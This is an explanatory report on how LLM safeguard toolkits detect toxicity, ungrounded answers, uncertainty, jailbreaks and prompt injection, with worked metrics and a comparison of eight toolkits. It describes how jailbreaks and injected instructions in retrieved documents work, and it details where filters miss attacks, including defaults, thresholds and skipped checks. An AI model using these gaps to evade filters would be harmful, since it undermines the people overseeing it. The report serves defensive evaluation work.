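# What LLM safeguard toolkits leave out: uncertainty detectors and jailbreak filters

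## What safeguard toolkits do and how their checks are measured

A safeguard toolkit is software that runs one or more checks on the inputs and outputs of a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies add these checks because a model's training doesn't prevent every bad output. A bank's assistant might still insult customers, invent fees, or help someone who has found a way around its refusals. Most people in the field call such a check a guardrail. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk.

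Some checks are far more common than others. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) compares six toolkits in a table and marks all six as covering toxicity and hallucination, meaning invented or unsupported content. It marks three as covering uncertainty and none as covering robustness, the heading closest to resisting attacks. The table is from 2024 and is not a guide to current products, but it is still worth asking whether any given toolkit estimates if an answer is reliable and whether it filters inputs written to defeat the model's safety training.

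### The path of one message

AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, part of the manual for Amazon's cloud service, gives the example of a bank whose assistant answers questions from its fee schedule. When a customer asks about the transaction charge on a credit card, the toolkit runs its input checks before the question reaches the generator, the language model that writes the answer. These checks can be very simple. The starter set-up in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide to running NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, blocks any message that contains an email address, a person's name, a phone number or a listed word such as "password", so it would also block a customer's question about how to reset a password. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* explains that an input check can also alter a message instead of rejecting it, for example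 by masking personal data.

The application then fetches passages from the fee schedule and gives them to the generator with the question. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Toolkits can run checks here too. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists separate stages for retrieved documents, the course of a conversation and calls to outside tools, though input and output checks are the most common.

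Suppose the generator answers that the transaction charge is 23.99%. The fee schedule lists that figure, but as the charge for late credit-card payments, so an output check that compares the answer with the schedule should fail the answer. What the customer then receives depends on a setting. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* lists two actions: block the answer and show a stock message, or only record the detection. Under the second setting, the customer still gets the wrong charge. In this report, a detector is a model or rule that scores a text for one kind of problem, and a filter is a detector whose result blocks or changes a message.

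A toolkit can also rewrite the output. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the patient's name is Kevin in a medical summary but Jane in the source, and the service returns the sentence with the name changed to Jane.

A check can come too late when an application displays an answer while the model is still generating it, as many do. AWS warns that with this kind of streaming, an irrelevant answer can reach the user in full before the check flags it. One remedy is to check during generation. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes a pilot study in which most unsafe outputs could be detected early, for instance within the first quarter of the text.

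### What each kind of check measures

A toxicity detector scores the user's or the generator's text for abusive or offensive wording. Xie and colleagues describe toxic responses as rude, disrespectful or otherwise unreasonable, and they concede that people will disagree about particular cases. Detectors tend to err by flagging harmless text. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), for example, points to detoxification methods that suppress language because a classifier flags expressions that are fine in their context. The score does not measure factual accuracy, so a polite sentence such as "The transaction charge is 23.99%" can pass whether or not it is true.

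A groundedness check needs at least two texts, an answer and a source, and tests whether the source supports the answer. Microsoft built its version on natural language inference, a standard task in which a model decides whether the source entails a claim, refutes it, or does neither. AWS instead scores each answer and blocks those below a minimum the developer sets, such as 0.7. It counts any new information in the answer as ungrounded, and in its default tier even a reasonable inference or a conversational phrase lowers the score. The check can run only on output, and it can't be used when an assistant answers from memory, because there is no source to compare the answer with.

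An uncertainty score fills some of that space. It estimates how likely the generator's answer is to be wrong without any reference answer, using signals from the generator itself. The simplest version uses the probabilities that the generator assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote. For an answer of T tokens,

p(answer | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where each factor is the probability of that token given everything before it. A low product means high uncertainty. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59; thirty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.04, so a long answer can look doubtful merely because it is long. Other methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how far they disagree, or put a follow-up question to the model about whether its answer was correct.

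A developer's choice among these methods depends on how much of the model's output and internal state they can access. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, call a method black-box if it needs only the generated text and white-box if it needs token probabilities or internal states. Xie and colleagues use a middle class, grey-box, for methods that need only the output probabilities. If a provider returns only text, the developer can't use the product of token probabilities and has to generate repeated samples instead, which takes more compute.

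A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content that its safety training is meant to block, and a jailbreak filter scores incoming prompts for signs of one. *SoK* (2025), a systematic study of these filters, classifies them by whether they examine a token, a whole message or an entire session. Detecting jailbreaks differs from detecting toxicity, because a jailbreak can be polite and a furious complaint about a bank fee may be toxic without being an attack. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) therefore treats content safety and manipulation as two detection tasks, although a single model performs both.

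Some set-ups combine several tasks in one check. In a sample check from Red Hat, a language model receives the user's message with ten rules and must answer yes or no to whether the message should be blocked. The rules cover abusive language, personal information, attempts to make the assistant forget its rules, and computer code. Because the model answers only yes or no, the developer has no record of which rule a blocked message broke. The matching check on the assistant's answers has six conditions, none of which concerns whether the answer is true.

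### False or ungrounded, uncertain or false, jailbreak or injection

An answer can be true and still fail a groundedness check. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but contradicts the text. An answer can also be false but consistent with the information the model had. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Someone asks it about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Games in Paris, and it names Tokyo. Bang and colleagues don't call this a hallucination, because they define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the supplied text, and judge truth separately, against established facts about the world.

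A filter that rewrites answers to match a source can introduce errors when the source is out of date. In another of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate, the generator outputs 5%, and the source gives 4.5% as of July 2024. The service changes the answer to 4.5%. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the service, working as designed, has replaced a true answer with a false one. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources current.

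A model can also be certain of an answer that is false. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently got right when asked directly, then put the same questions in differently worded prompts with equivalent meaning. The models sometimes switched to a wrong answer, in some cases with high certainty. This happened in all three model families they tested, both before and after training to follow instructions, though the models were all small (seven to nine billion parameters). An uncertainty filter would pass these confident wrong answers. It would also block some correct answers, since a model can be uncertain and still be right.

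Jailbreaking and prompt injection are different attacks, but Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application by exploiting the way it joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted instructions. The untrusted text might come from the user, or from a web page or email that the assistant has to summarise. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, LLMs do not inherently distinguish data from instructions.

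Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a vendor's article, notes that OWASP, a software-security organisation, groups prompt injection and jailbreaking together in its 2025 list of risks. The distinction is still useful to someone buying a filter, because a filter that scores only the customer's message never receives an instruction hidden in a retrieved document. The hidden instruction may also ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, so a detector trained on dangerous requests would have little to detect.

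### One filter, 100 prompts

Suppose a tester runs a jailbreak filter on 100 prompts, of which 20 are jailbreaks and 80 are harmless. To keep the arithmetic short, the filter gives each prompt one of only three possible scores.

| Score | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts | Jailbreaks as share of row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 64 | 3% |
| All | 20 | 80 | 20% |

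If the developer blocks only prompts that score 0.9 or higher, the filter catches 12 of the 20 jailbreaks, a true-positive rate of 60%. It also blocks 4 of the 80 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 5%. Precision, the share of blocked prompts that are jailbreaks, is 12 of 16, or 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the true-positive rate to 90% and the false-positive rate to 20%, and precision drops to 53%. A threshold and the true-positive and false-positive rates it produces are called an operating point.

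Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and test sets usually contain a far higher share of attacks than a bank's customers would send. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, then out of 100,000 prompts the stricter threshold catches 60 of 100 jailbreaks and blocks 4,995 harmless messages. Precision falls from 75% to about 1%, even though the detection rate and the false positive rate are unchanged.

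AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the filter's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the filter scores a random jailbreak above a random harmless prompt, counting a tie as half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one jailbreak and one harmless prompt. The jailbreak scores higher in 1,296 of them and ties in 248, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 124) / 1,600, or 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a filter that scored every jailbreak above every harmless prompt would get 1.

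A filter with an AUROC of 0.89 can still be useless. If the bank will accept false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless prompts, it can't use this filter, because even the strictest threshold blocks 5% of them. A true-positive rate at a stated false-positive rate is therefore more useful to a buyer than AUROC alone.

A calibrated score matches observed frequency, so about 90% of the prompts that score 0.9 should be jailbreaks, but here only 75% are. The developer could calibrate the three scores on this test set by relabeling them as 0.75, 0.33 and 0.03. The AUROC would stay at 0.89 because the order of the prompts would not change. The new scores can lose their calibration when the mix of prompts changes. Choosing a threshold does not calibrate scores either. AWS's threshold of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of answers at that score are grounded. AWS tells customers to test their thresholds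 again if they change tiers, because the two tiers can score the same answer differently.

The same measures apply to the other checks once the tester decides what counts as a positive, such as an abusive text, an unsupported answer or a wrong answer. These measures do not cover delay or cost, so *SoK* compares jailbreak filters on efficiency as well as security and usefulness to ordinary users.

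### Four degrees of coverage gap

A coverage gap is the set of problems an application faces that its checks don't catch. These gaps come in four degrees, and a table of tick marks doesn't show most of them.

The simplest gap is a check that the toolkit lacks. Dong and colleagues' 2024 survey recorded no robustness check in any of the six toolkits it covered.

At the next level, the check exists only through an outside integration. The toolkit can connect to a detector, but the developer must find one, connect it and often pay for it. The same survey gives the toolkit Guardrails AI a tick for toxicity, but explains in the text that applications needing a toxicity check can add classifier models. The tick is defensible, though a developer who installed only the toolkit might still have no toxicity detector.

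A toolkit can also include a check but leave it off by default. In Red Hat's guide, the configuration file lists the checks to run, and the starter file lists only one for personal data and one for fixed text patterns, not a jailbreak filter. Even when the right check is on, a setting that is easy to miss can make text skip it. AWS asks developers to label the source and the customer's question so that the groundedness check can find them, but text with only those labels skips every other check, including the one for prompt attacks. Adding a groundedness check can therefore stop the attack check from covering the customer's question, unless the developer adds a further label to restore it.

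Finally, a check can run and still miss many of the errors it is meant to catch. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on three models and four tasks. On short factual questions, every family of scores did better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. On answers that had to stick to a supplied text, most came much closer to chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. For one model on that task, Llama-2-13B, counting the tokens in the answer reached 0.75, while the best uncertainty score reached 0.69. Unsupported claims appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of answers and 85% of the longest fifth. The researchers chose these small, old models because human annotators had already marked their answers for errors, and newer models may behave differently. But a toolkit that ran one of these scores on Llama-2-13B's summaries would be credited with an uncertainty check that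 performs worse than counting tokens.

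## IBM's detector library and the confidence of the detectors themselves

A developer can work carefully on the uncertainty in a detector's verdicts and still have no check on whether the language model's answers are reliable. IBM Research's detector library is a well-documented case. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes ten small classifiers that a company can put around a language model, even a model it can't retrain.

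### Ten detectors, three named as deployed

Four of the ten detectors look for hateful or discriminatory language: explicit hate, implicit hate, stigma, and pronouns that could refer to either of two people. Two look for problems that depend on the setting, which are breaches of social norms and topics the company has put off limits. One detects AI-written text, and another detects answers that the supplied text doesn't support. Of the last two, one looks for advice that is dangerous in a non-obvious way, such as lighting a match to find a gas leak, and the other covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks. The library therefore has a groundedness check and a jailbreak detector, but no uncertainty score for the generator's answers.

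IBM wanted detectors that needed little enough computing power to run on a large volume of text. Most began as BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model that developers use to classify text. The team used an automated search over model designs to find one that kept 95% of the accuracy of a standard-size BERT model and ran seven times as fast on an ordinary processor. It has roughly 30 million parameters, while a large language model has billions.

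Labelled examples were scarcer. There were hardly any for stigma, so the researchers took stigmas from the psychology literature, prompted a language model to generate more statements in the same pattern, and labelled the results by hand. For unsupported answers, they added about 22,500 synthetic examples to two public data sets. This raised the detector's average AUROC over nine test sets from 0.776 with the public data alone to 0.822, about the same as a rival detector with 11 billion parameters (0.815). With the synthetic data alone, the average was 0.748, and the score on one set of dialogues was 0.487, slightly worse than guessing.

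IBM tested its detectors in an experimental prompting laboratory with more than 25,000 internal users before deciding whether to add them to its commercial platform. The paper's introduction mentions "the detectors" in general, but the passage on the deployment names only three: explicit hate, implicit hate and stigma. Achintalwar and colleagues don't report that the groundedness or jailbreak detector ran there, though both are among the ten they list. They also give no test results for the jailbreak detector and describe comprehensive detection of jailbreak attacks as work in progress.

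### Uncertainty about the label, not the answer

Users of the laboratory found that the implicit-hate detector flagged a lot of harmless text. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence, meaning that the detector gave high probabilities to labels that were often wrong, especially "hate". Its training examples came from a narrow range of sources, such as social media posts, and it did badly on other styles of writing. It flagged 85% of about 5,000 harmless texts from a different source.

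All the uncertainty methods in the paper address this problem, and IBM's team didn't apply them to the generator's answers. Even a perfectly calibrated implicit-hate detector would give no indication that the bank assistant's 23.99% transaction charge was wrong.

In the first method, ensembling, the researchers trained five copies of the detector from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. On unfamiliar text, those probabilities can differ widely, which pulls the average away from the extremes. If the copies give probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 that a message is hateful, the average is 0.65, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 lets the message through even though two of the copies scored it 0.95 or higher.

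The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester groups a detector's predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector makes 80 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 68 right (85%), then makes 20 at 60% confidence and gets 12 right (60%). Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. Ensembling reduced the implicit-hate detector's ECE from 0.11 to 0.04.

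The gain on the harmless texts is harder to interpret. At a threshold of 0.7, a single detector got 78% of them right and the ensemble got 90%. The single detector had earlier got only 15% right, apparently at a lower threshold, so most of the improvement from 15% to 90% may come from the threshold rather than from averaging. Because this test set contains no hateful text, a detector that never flagged anything would score 100%.

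### Conformal prediction, step by step

An ensemble still gives a verdict on every text. With conformal prediction, a detector can abstain. The standard procedure, which *SAFER* (2025) sets out, works like this:

1. The developer runs the detector on labelled texts that it didn't see in training. Each text gets a score of one minus the probability that the detector gave to the true label. If the detector gave the true label 0.95, the score is 0.05. A high score means that the detector was badly wrong.
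2. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, say 10%, and sorts the n scores from low to high. The cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 texts that is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new text, the procedure keeps every label whose own score (one minus its probability) is no higher than the cut-off. Here that means every label with a probability of at least 0.30. These labels form the prediction set.
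4. If the detector gives "hate" 0.95 and "not hate" 0.05, only "hate" remains and the detector flags the text. If it gives them 0.60 and 0.40, both remain and it abstains.

A set can also be empty, which *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats as a sign that the input is too unusual to classify. IBM's detector produced only three sets: hate, not hate, or both. The team used a more complex score that tends to give larger sets for difficult texts, but the steps are the same.

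In return, the developer gets a guarantee that the prediction set will contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, as long as the new texts come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The guarantee applies to the sets, not the verdicts, and a set with both labels is always correct.

Achintalwar and colleagues used about 4,000 held-out texts to set the cut-off and tested on about 4,000 others. They aimed for 90% coverage and got 90.4%. The detector abstained on 38% of the test texts.

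| Measure | All test texts | Texts with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| True-positive rate | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The 3% improvement that the paper reports is a rise from 0.67 to 0.70 in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. This compares the detector's performance on all the texts with its performance on the 62% that were easier for it. The true-positive rate fell slightly. Despite the 90% guarantee, the detector's verdicts were only 85% accurate, because all the errors fall on texts with a single label, and 9.6% of all texts is about 15% of the 62%.

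The detector does abstain on hard cases, since the accuracy figures imply that it would have been right on only about 64% of them. But an application still has to handle those texts. Working back from the rounded figures, about 1,400 of the 4,000 test texts were hateful, and the detector abstained on roughly half of these. If the application lets every abstained text through, it stops only about 30% of the hateful texts, compared with 68% for the plain detector. If it blocks them all, it stops more than 80%, but it also blocks over a third of the harmless texts, about twice as many as the plain detector does. Abstention is valuable if a person or a better model can review the 38% of texts on which the detector abstains, but a person can't do this for a chat assistant that must reply in a second or two.

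Combining the two methods didn't help much. With the ensemble, the detector abstained on 40% of texts and F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.67.

A more basic problem is that the held-out and test texts came from the same data set. The proof in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) assumes independent samples from one distribution, and this test satisfies that assumption about as well as any test could. The guarantee doesn't hold for the laboratory, where the false alarms arose because users' text differed from the training data. IBM would have needed labelled text from the laboratory to restore the guarantee.

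### From the library to Granite Guardian

Many of the same researchers later built a single guard model that covers much of what the separate detectors did. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes this language model, which comes in sizes of 2 and 8 billion parameters. The developer gives it a text and the definition of one risk, and it outputs Yes or No. The built-in definitions include jailbreaking and groundedness, so the two detectors missing from the laboratory's list have counterparts in a model that anyone can download. They don't include ambiguous pronouns or AI-written text, though developers can write their own definitions.

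The models that provide this coverage are slower. IBM's documentation recommends them where moderate cost and delay are acceptable, such as for monitoring and spot checks. For stricter limits, it suggests a separate 38-million-parameter detector for hate, abuse and profanity, similar in size and purpose to those in the old library. Developers who need a very fast check are therefore again limited to detecting toxicity.

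Padhi and colleagues also used the guard model's uncertainty to decide what to label. After a first round of training, they ran the model on new examples and sent human annotators 1,000 to which it gave Yes and No almost equal probability. Three people labelled each text independently. Their agreement was lowest on jailbreaking, at 0.725 for prompts and 0.670 for responses, while it was above 0.8 for most other categories. Any jailbreak score calibrated on such labels will reflect that disagreement.

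To get a probability of risk, the developer takes the 20 most probable first tokens of the model's answer, adds up the probabilities for all variants of "Yes" and, separately, "No", then divides the "Yes" total by the sum of both totals. If "Yes" has 0.50, "yes" has 0.10 and "No" has 0.20, the result is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. On combined test sets, the 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.871 for harmful content and 0.854 for groundedness. The smaller model reached 0.782 on harmful content. Those tests used the general definition of harm, not the one for jailbreaking. AUROC does not measure whether the scores are calibrated.

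IBM's explanatory material nevertheless encourages readers to take the score at face value. Harkar, in *What is Granite Guardian?*, sorts risk scores into low (0 to 0.3), medium (0.4 to 0.7, for review) and high (0.8 to 1.0, to flag or restrict), and describes the score as the seriousness or likelihood of the risk. These differ, since a mild insult can be almost certain to count as profanity, while a veiled threat, though more serious, might score only 0.6. Even if the score is read as a likelihood, the bands mean little until someone has checked the scores against outcomes.

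IBM has since replaced version 3.3 of the model with Granite Guardian 4.1, which adds further risk definitions.

### Are guard models' scores calibrated?

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models, none from IBM, on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), a paper accepted for a 2025 conference. The average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 0.144 for the best model, WildGuard, to 0.285 for Meta's original Llama Guard. The researchers consider anything above 0.10 poor. Several models made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

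Calibration was worse on jailbreaks. On a set of adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an excellent F1 of 0.928 but an ECE of 0.349. This is a problem for any plan to have a guard model pass doubtful cases to a person, because its confidence is least informative on the prompts that attackers write.

Some of the miscalibration comes from how the models process their input. When Liu and colleagues gave them a blank message, one version of Aegis Guard put the chance that it was safe at only 29%. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank response a 63% chance of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one, although an empty response can't be harmful.

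Developers can try to correct the scores without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which makes its probabilities less extreme if the constant is above 1 but never changes which label ranks first. Contextual calibration measures the model's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. Neither method worked in every case. Temperature scaling barely changed WildGuard's average on prompts (0.144 to 0.140). Contextual calibration improved the original Llama Guard a little (0.285 to 0.258) but made WildGuard much worse (0.144 to 0.241).

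A 2026 conference paper, *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, is more encouraging. It covers 18 guard models, including Granite Guardian, on ten benchmarks. As released, the models were still miscalibrated, with ECEs from 0.06 to 0.28, but correction brought ECE below 0.025 in most cases. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others, whereas the 2026 paper also tried more flexible corrections that can reshape the whole range of scores. It also uses the corrected scores in a workable method for handling abstentions. A small guard model decides the clear cases and defers the uncertain ones to a larger model, which saves money with little loss of accuracy.

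Better classification hasn't brought better calibration. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard is among the strongest classifiers but makes more errors at over 90% confidence than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard scores how well a text fits each class instead of predicting the label directly, and it had the lowest average ECE, 0.0875. That result comes from the model's developers, and it is still more than twice the ECE IBM reported for its small ensemble, though on different data. Hu observes in *Safety-Flag* that most evaluations of moderation models still report only accuracy on individual benchmarks, so a buyer may find no calibration figure.

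Many commercial guard models don't expose their probabilities, which rules out these corrections. For these models, *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to predict the probability that the guard model's verdict on an input is correct. The application can then abstain when that probability is low, but the second model's probabilities need calibrating too.

Even when a product returns a number called "confidence", that number may not measure how likely the model is to be right. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, audited a new type of model that chooses among fixed options in one step. Developers have begun to use these models for policy checks, and Delaunay also tested them as a filter for prompt injection. In the models with under 10 billion parameters, the confidence field is calculated from the option probabilities and measures how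 concentrated they are, not how often the model is right. In his example from a hospital triage task, the model gives its chosen option a probability of 0.896, but the confidence field is 0.632. An application set to abstain below 0.7 would act on that decision if it used the probability and withhold it if it used the confidence field.

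## Which checks current toolkits include and omit

All eight safeguard toolkits in the table below offer a filter against jailbreaks, prompt injection or both. Only NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails clearly offers an uncertainty score, and a developer has to turn it on. In 2024, it was still reasonable to expect a toolkit to lack both kinds of check.

LLMGuard, a 2024 research prototype by Goyal, Hira and colleagues, monitors conversations with five detectors, for racial bias, violence, forbidden topics, personal information and toxicity. Goyal and colleagues list misleading content among the risks that led them to build it, but none of the detectors checks whether an answer is true or likely to be true, and none checks for attacks. LLMGuard is unrelated to LLM Guard, an open-source product from Protect AI with a much longer list of checks.

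### Eight toolkits and five checks

The table marks each check's coverage gap as "absent", "add-on" if the developer must connect a separate detector, or "optional" if the check comes with the toolkit but is off until the developer configures it. "Weak" appears only where the maker has published figures.

| Toolkit | Toxicity | Groundedness | Uncertainty score | Jailbreak filter | Prompt-injection filter |
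|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails 0.24.1 (autumn 2026) | Optional | Optional | Optional; a second as an add-on | Optional; one rule weak at its default | Optional for user messages; add-on for retrieved text |
| LLM Guard 0.3.16 (May 2025) | Optional | Optional, against the prompt only | Absent | Absent as a separate check | Optional |
| Guardrails AI | Add-on | Add-on | Add-on at most | Add-on | Add-on |
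| Google Model Armor (September 2026) | Optional | Absent in 2025 | Absent in 2025 | Optional | Optional |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (2025) | Optional | Optional | Absent | Optional | Optional |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety (2025) | Optional | Optional | Absent | Optional | Optional |
| OpenAI Guardrails (2025) | Optional | Optional | Absent | Optional | Optional |
| Meta's LlamaFirewall (2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Optional | Optional |

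The entries dated 2025 describe the products as they stood that year, and their makers may have added checks since. Hosted services can also change without any action by the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, a new filter version, v4, became the default on 18 September 2026 for everyone whose settings point to "Latest". A bank using that setting may therefore get different results in October from a threshold it tested in August.

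Some of the products in the eight rows overlap. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can run checks from Guardrails AI and Meta's Llama Guard. TrustyAI, the open-source project behind the safety features of Red Hat's OpenShift AI, uses its management software to deploy NeMo Guardrails, according to Red Hat's manual for version 3.5, so it has no row of its own. A customer who compares Red Hat's product with NVIDIA's may be comparing the same detectors.

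Optional checks also take different amounts of work to set up. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, the developer adds each check to a configuration file, so a fresh installation with an empty file checks nothing. NVIDIA counts 36 built-in sets of checks in its *Rail Engine Support*, but many of them are connections to other companies' services, including those of Cisco, CrowdStrike and Zscaler. Guardrails AI leaves even more to the developer, who installs each check as a separate package.

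Even a check that the developer has turned on may do nothing. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 fixed a fault in which NeMo Guardrails counted a content-safety check as passed when it couldn't interpret the guard model's reply. The same release fixed a similar fault in the toolkit's server, which returned a pass when an application requested checks that couldn't run on the messages it had sent. The server now returns an error. A patch, 0.24.1, then let the content-safety checks parse replies from Nemotron 3.5, one of NVIDIA's own models.

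### Attack filters have become common

The attack filters in the table differ in what they examine. Amazon has one filter for "prompt attacks", which covers both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields examines the user's message and any attached documents separately. OpenAI's toolkit has one check for jailbreaks and another for tool calls that depart from what the user asked for. On 28 September 2026, Google previewed exclusion rules for its filters for prompt attacks and offensive content. Customers can use the rules to list words, phrases and patterns to reduce false alarms, so the filters evidently flag some harmless text.

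Unlike older toolkits, LlamaFirewall has a jailbreak classifier but no toxicity detector. Meta built it for agents, which are language models that use tools and take actions. It also checks the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has diverted it and scans for insecure code.

The LLM Guard toolkit has 15 checks for prompts and 21 for answers, all listed in Protect AI's *LLM Guard*. One looks for prompt injection, and AppSecSanta's product review, also titled *LLM Guard*, reports that it catches instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs. No listed check is named for jailbreaks. The list includes a check for how long an answer takes to read, but none for how likely the answer is to be wrong.

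LLM Guard's age matters more for this filter than for its other checks. The last release in Protect AI's *Changelog* is from 19 May 2025. In *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post on the blog of the security company Grepture, Ben reports that the project's code became read-only on 9 July 2026, after Palo Alto Networks had bought Protect AI. Grepture sells a competing product, so it has an interest in making the news sound urgent. But the argument is sound for attack filters, because attackers change their methods and a frozen detector doesn't change with them. A frozen toxicity detector should lose accuracy more slowly, because most insults change little from year to year.

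### NVIDIA's default jailbreak settings

NVIDIA publishes default thresholds and test results for part of the jailbreak filter in NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two simple rules based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. NeMo Guardrails calculates perplexity with GPT-2 Large, an old, small model.

The first rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result exceeds 89.79, so long prompts made of predictable text get high scores. The second rule calculates the perplexity of the prompt's beginning and end, and flags the prompt if either exceeds 1,845.65. It is meant to catch the near-random strings that some automated attacks attach to a request. NVIDIA's general explanation, that jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity, fits only the second rule, because higher perplexity lowers a prompt's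 score under the first.

At its default threshold, the first rule caught 31% of the jailbreaks in NVIDIA's data and flagged 7.4% of the other prompts. It missed most jailbreaks because NVIDIA set the threshold at their average score, which a few very high scores pulled above the median of 47.32. If one in 1,000 prompts were a jailbreak, the rule would catch about 31 jailbreaks in every 100,000 prompts and flag more than 7,400 harmless ones.

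NVIDIA partly defends those figures. Its staff reviewed the false alarms and found some mislabelled examples and many prompts that resembled a developer's standing instructions to a model, which a bank's customers would rarely type. NVIDIA considers the rule generally safe for simple question answering, but warns that both rules will produce significantly more false alarms on code and on languages other than English. A bank with Spanish-speaking customers therefore couldn't rely on the published rate.

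The second rule has much better figures. It caught 49 of 50 attacks and flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 attacks, which guarantees a result of about 49 out of 50, so the detection figure doesn't show how well the rule catches other attacks. The false-positive rate is better evidence because NVIDIA didn't use the harmless prompts to set the threshold.

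NeMo Guardrails also has a trained jailbreak detector. It converts the prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning) and passes that to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. NVIDIA gives no detection rate for this detector where it reports the figures for the two rules.

### "Injection detection" is not always a prompt-injection filter

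The "injection detection" check in NeMo Guardrails searches the generator's output for Python code, database commands, page templates and web scripts that could do damage if another program ran them, according to an older edition of NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, for version 0.20.0. This is useful for an assistant connected to a database, but it isn't a prompt-injection filter, because it doesn't examine the email or web page that the assistant has just read.

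NVIDIA's tutorial on its jailbreak model also presents it as a way to block prompt injection, but the tutorial is about user input, not retrieved documents. NeMo Guardrails has 11 checks that can run on retrieved text. Eight detect or mask personal data. The other three are a limit on bloated text, a search for fixed patterns, and a slot for any text classifier from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. A developer could put a prompt-injection detector in that slot, so the table lists it as an add-on.

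For agents, NeMo Guardrails can also check each tool call and each tool result. One of these checks uses a language model to judge the result, so it might catch instructions hidden in a fetched web page.

### A "hallucination" check that is an uncertainty score

NeMo Guardrails has 36 checks that can run on an answer. Eight detect or mask personal data, and six use the retrieved passages, mostly to test whether they support the answer. Two estimate uncertainty, though neither has "uncertainty" in its name.

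The more important of the two is called "self check hallucination". According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, it is a variation on the published method SelfCheckGPT and works when there is no source text. The toolkit has the generator answer the same question again, twice by default, then has a language model check whether the original answer agrees with the others. If the model finds that it doesn't, the toolkit either replaces the original answer with "I don't know the answer to that" or sends it with a warning.

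Suppose the bank's assistant has lost access to the fee schedule and wrongly answers from memory that the transaction charge is 23.99%. The toolkit blocks this answer if the two extra answers are 3% and 2.5%, because they disagree with it, but lets it through if they are also 23.99%.

This measures disagreement among repeated answers, so it is an uncertainty score even though it isn't called one. The table counts it despite its yes-or-no result because it still separates answers that the generator repeats from answers that it doesn't. With only a yes or no, the developer can't adjust a threshold to trade missed errors against false alarms, and there is no probability to calibrate.

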